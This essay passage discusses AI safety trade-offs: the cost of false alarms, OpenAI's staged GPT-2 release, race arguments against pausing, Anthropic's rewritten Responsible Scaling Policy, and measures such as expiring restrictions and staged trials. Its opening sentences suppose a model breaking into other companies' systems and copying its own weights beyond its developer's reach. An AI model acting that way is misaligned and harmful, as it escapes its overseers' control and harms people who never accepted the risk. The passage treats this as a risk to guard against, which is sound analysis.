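An AI evaluation failure that only wastes computing time or spoils the evaluation's own results is much like payment fraud, and a team can reasonably accept some of these failures. But a model that breaks into another company's systems harms people who never agreed to the risk. If a model copied its own weights to machines its developer couldn't find, the loss might be unlimited and irreversible, and no insurer could estimate it from past claims.

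### GPT-2 and the next warning

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of fairly convincing text. OpenAI released only a small version at first because it feared people might use the full model to produce fake news, spam or abuse. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two graduate students at Brown University had built and published a copy of similar size, using about $50,000 of computing.

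Many researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger of GPT-2, and some suspected a publicity stunt. Newspapers had reported that the model was too dangerous to release, a stronger claim than OpenAI had made. Critics still bring up GPT-2 when a developer warns about a new model, and people often say the episode made such warnings less credible.

Nobody has measured that loss of credibility, and one false alarm shouldn't have caused much of it. Suppose 90 per cent of a careful developer's warnings are false, a rate that might be justified if the harm would be severe, and all of a publicity-seeker's warnings are false. One false warning then multiplies the odds that a developer is seeking publicity by only 1.11. The GPT-2 warning may not have been false, either, since the slow release gave other people time to study the model and prepare.

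But listeners don't do this calculation, and a developer has to plan for how they actually react. OpenAI had described its decision as an experiment and admitted that it might be wrong, but most of the coverage left that admission out. A developer could protect its credibility better by stating beforehand what evidence would end the restriction and when it will report back, so that quietly lifting the restriction months later doesn't look like admitting a mistake.

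### When a careful developer stops

A developer that stops may also let a less careful competitor take the lead. Suppose a careful developer would have a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it led the field, and a careless one would have a 10 per cent chance. Suppose also that the careful developer currently has a 70 per cent chance of leading.

overall risk = 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 10% = 4.4%

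If a long pause cut the careful developer's chance of being in the lead to 50 per cent, the careless competitor alone would contribute a 5 per cent risk, so the pause would raise the overall risk even if it made the careful developer perfectly safe. A short pause that cut that chance only to 68 per cent would be worthwhile if it brought the careful developer's own risk below about 1.8 per cent. The argument is therefore much stronger against long pauses than short ones. OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 and still began to release Astra that September.

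Another weakness of the argument is that any developer can use it. If three companies each believe they are the most careful, at least two are wrong, and all three will keep going. In *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Mr Topaz, who has no security plan for his drones, is quite worried that somebody else will build them first and misuse them. Amber takes this as a sign that he can worry about things. Coral replies that fear of a rival is far more common than fear of how one's own system may behave, and is no substitute for it.

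Coral doesn't deny that the race may be real. She calls having to get a secure product to market before an insecure one "positively nightmarish", because the careful project would need far more resources or some other large advantage. Without such an advantage, a careful developer can't solve the problem alone, whether it stops or continues.

### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic relied on the competition argument when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary framework it uses to manage catastrophic risks. The first version, published in September 2023, defined levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each level required. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February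 2026, replaced that promise with more flexible responses, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the new policy's argument that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Responsible developers would also lose their ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also said that its thresholds were more ambiguous than it had expected, because tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed one.

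Anthropic replaced its promise to pause mainly with promises to publish. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for a roadmap of safety goals and for risk reports, and sets rules for outside review of the reports. The policy separates Anthropic's own commitments from its recommendations for the industry, and an appendix covers commitments that depend on competitors. *Time* reported that Anthropic would still delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of a catastrophe was significant.

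Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft, told Time he was worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually without any single moment that causes alarm. The criticism is serious because a fixed threshold lets outsiders see when a company has broken its promise. Under the new policy, Anthropic decides for itself whether it is ahead and whether the risk is significant. A company under commercial pressure is likely to underestimate the risk, and it has a reason to understate its lead if leading would require it to slow down.

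*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account by someone at Anthropic, expected some people to be upset by the loss of hard commitments. It pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might withdraw key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. That is a fair answer to the charge of breaking a contract. It also means the original promise was weaker than many people had thought, since Anthropic could drop it just when keeping it would put the company at a disadvantage.

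If Anthropic would never have paused alone, it is better for the public to know that than to rely on a promise the company wouldn't keep. But the change makes it more important that someone else can require a pause. GovAI notes that laws in California, New York and the EU have built on company policies like this one. A law that applied the same threshold to every developer would largely remove the competition argument, at least among the companies it covered. The voluntary policy is a poor substitute because it changes often. The changelog of Anthropic's July version lists four more revisions between April and 8 July 2026.

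### Making caution cheaper

Reducing the harm from each false alarm lets an organisation stop more often without losing more in total. One way is to give every restriction an expiry date, so that somebody has to argue for keeping it. This reverses the habit Herley describes, in which a measure stays because nobody can prove it useless. But people may renew restrictions automatically. Congress gave several surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act an expiry date at the end of 2005 and then extended them repeatedly. Anyone who asks for a renewal should have to show what the restriction has caught or how it performed in a drill. For safeguards like lifeboats, the expiry date should trigger a review, and the safeguard should stay in place until the review is over.

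Fast review also helps if the organisation pays for enough reviewers. From 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration charged drug companies fees, used the money to hire more staff and worked to deadlines, and approvals became much faster. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs, though the agency's own researchers disputed their data. To avoid giving its reviewers the same reason to hurry, a safety organisation could respond to a missed deadline by keeping the work on hold and adding a second reviewer, rather than approving the work automatically.

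Staged trials reduce the possible loss from a missed problem. An evaluation team might begin with one closely watched run, then do ten and then a hundred, and look for trouble before each increase. After n runs without a failure, if the runs are independent and somebody would have noticed any failure, the team can be about 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. Three hundred clean runs therefore support the claim that the rate is below 1 per cent, but not that it is below one in a million. Early stages also provide little evidence about dangers that appear only at full scale, such as when hundreds of agents work together.

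An organisation can't tune its level of caution unless it counts false alarms as well as misses. For every stop, it should record who called it, how likely that person thought the danger was, how long the stop lasted and what was found afterwards. It should also review a random sample of the runs it allowed, to find misses that did no harm. Suppose a year's record shows 50 stops of two days each, 3 of them for real dangers. The 47 false alarms lost 94 days, and at 99 days for each miss avoided, the 3 justified stops saved 297 days.
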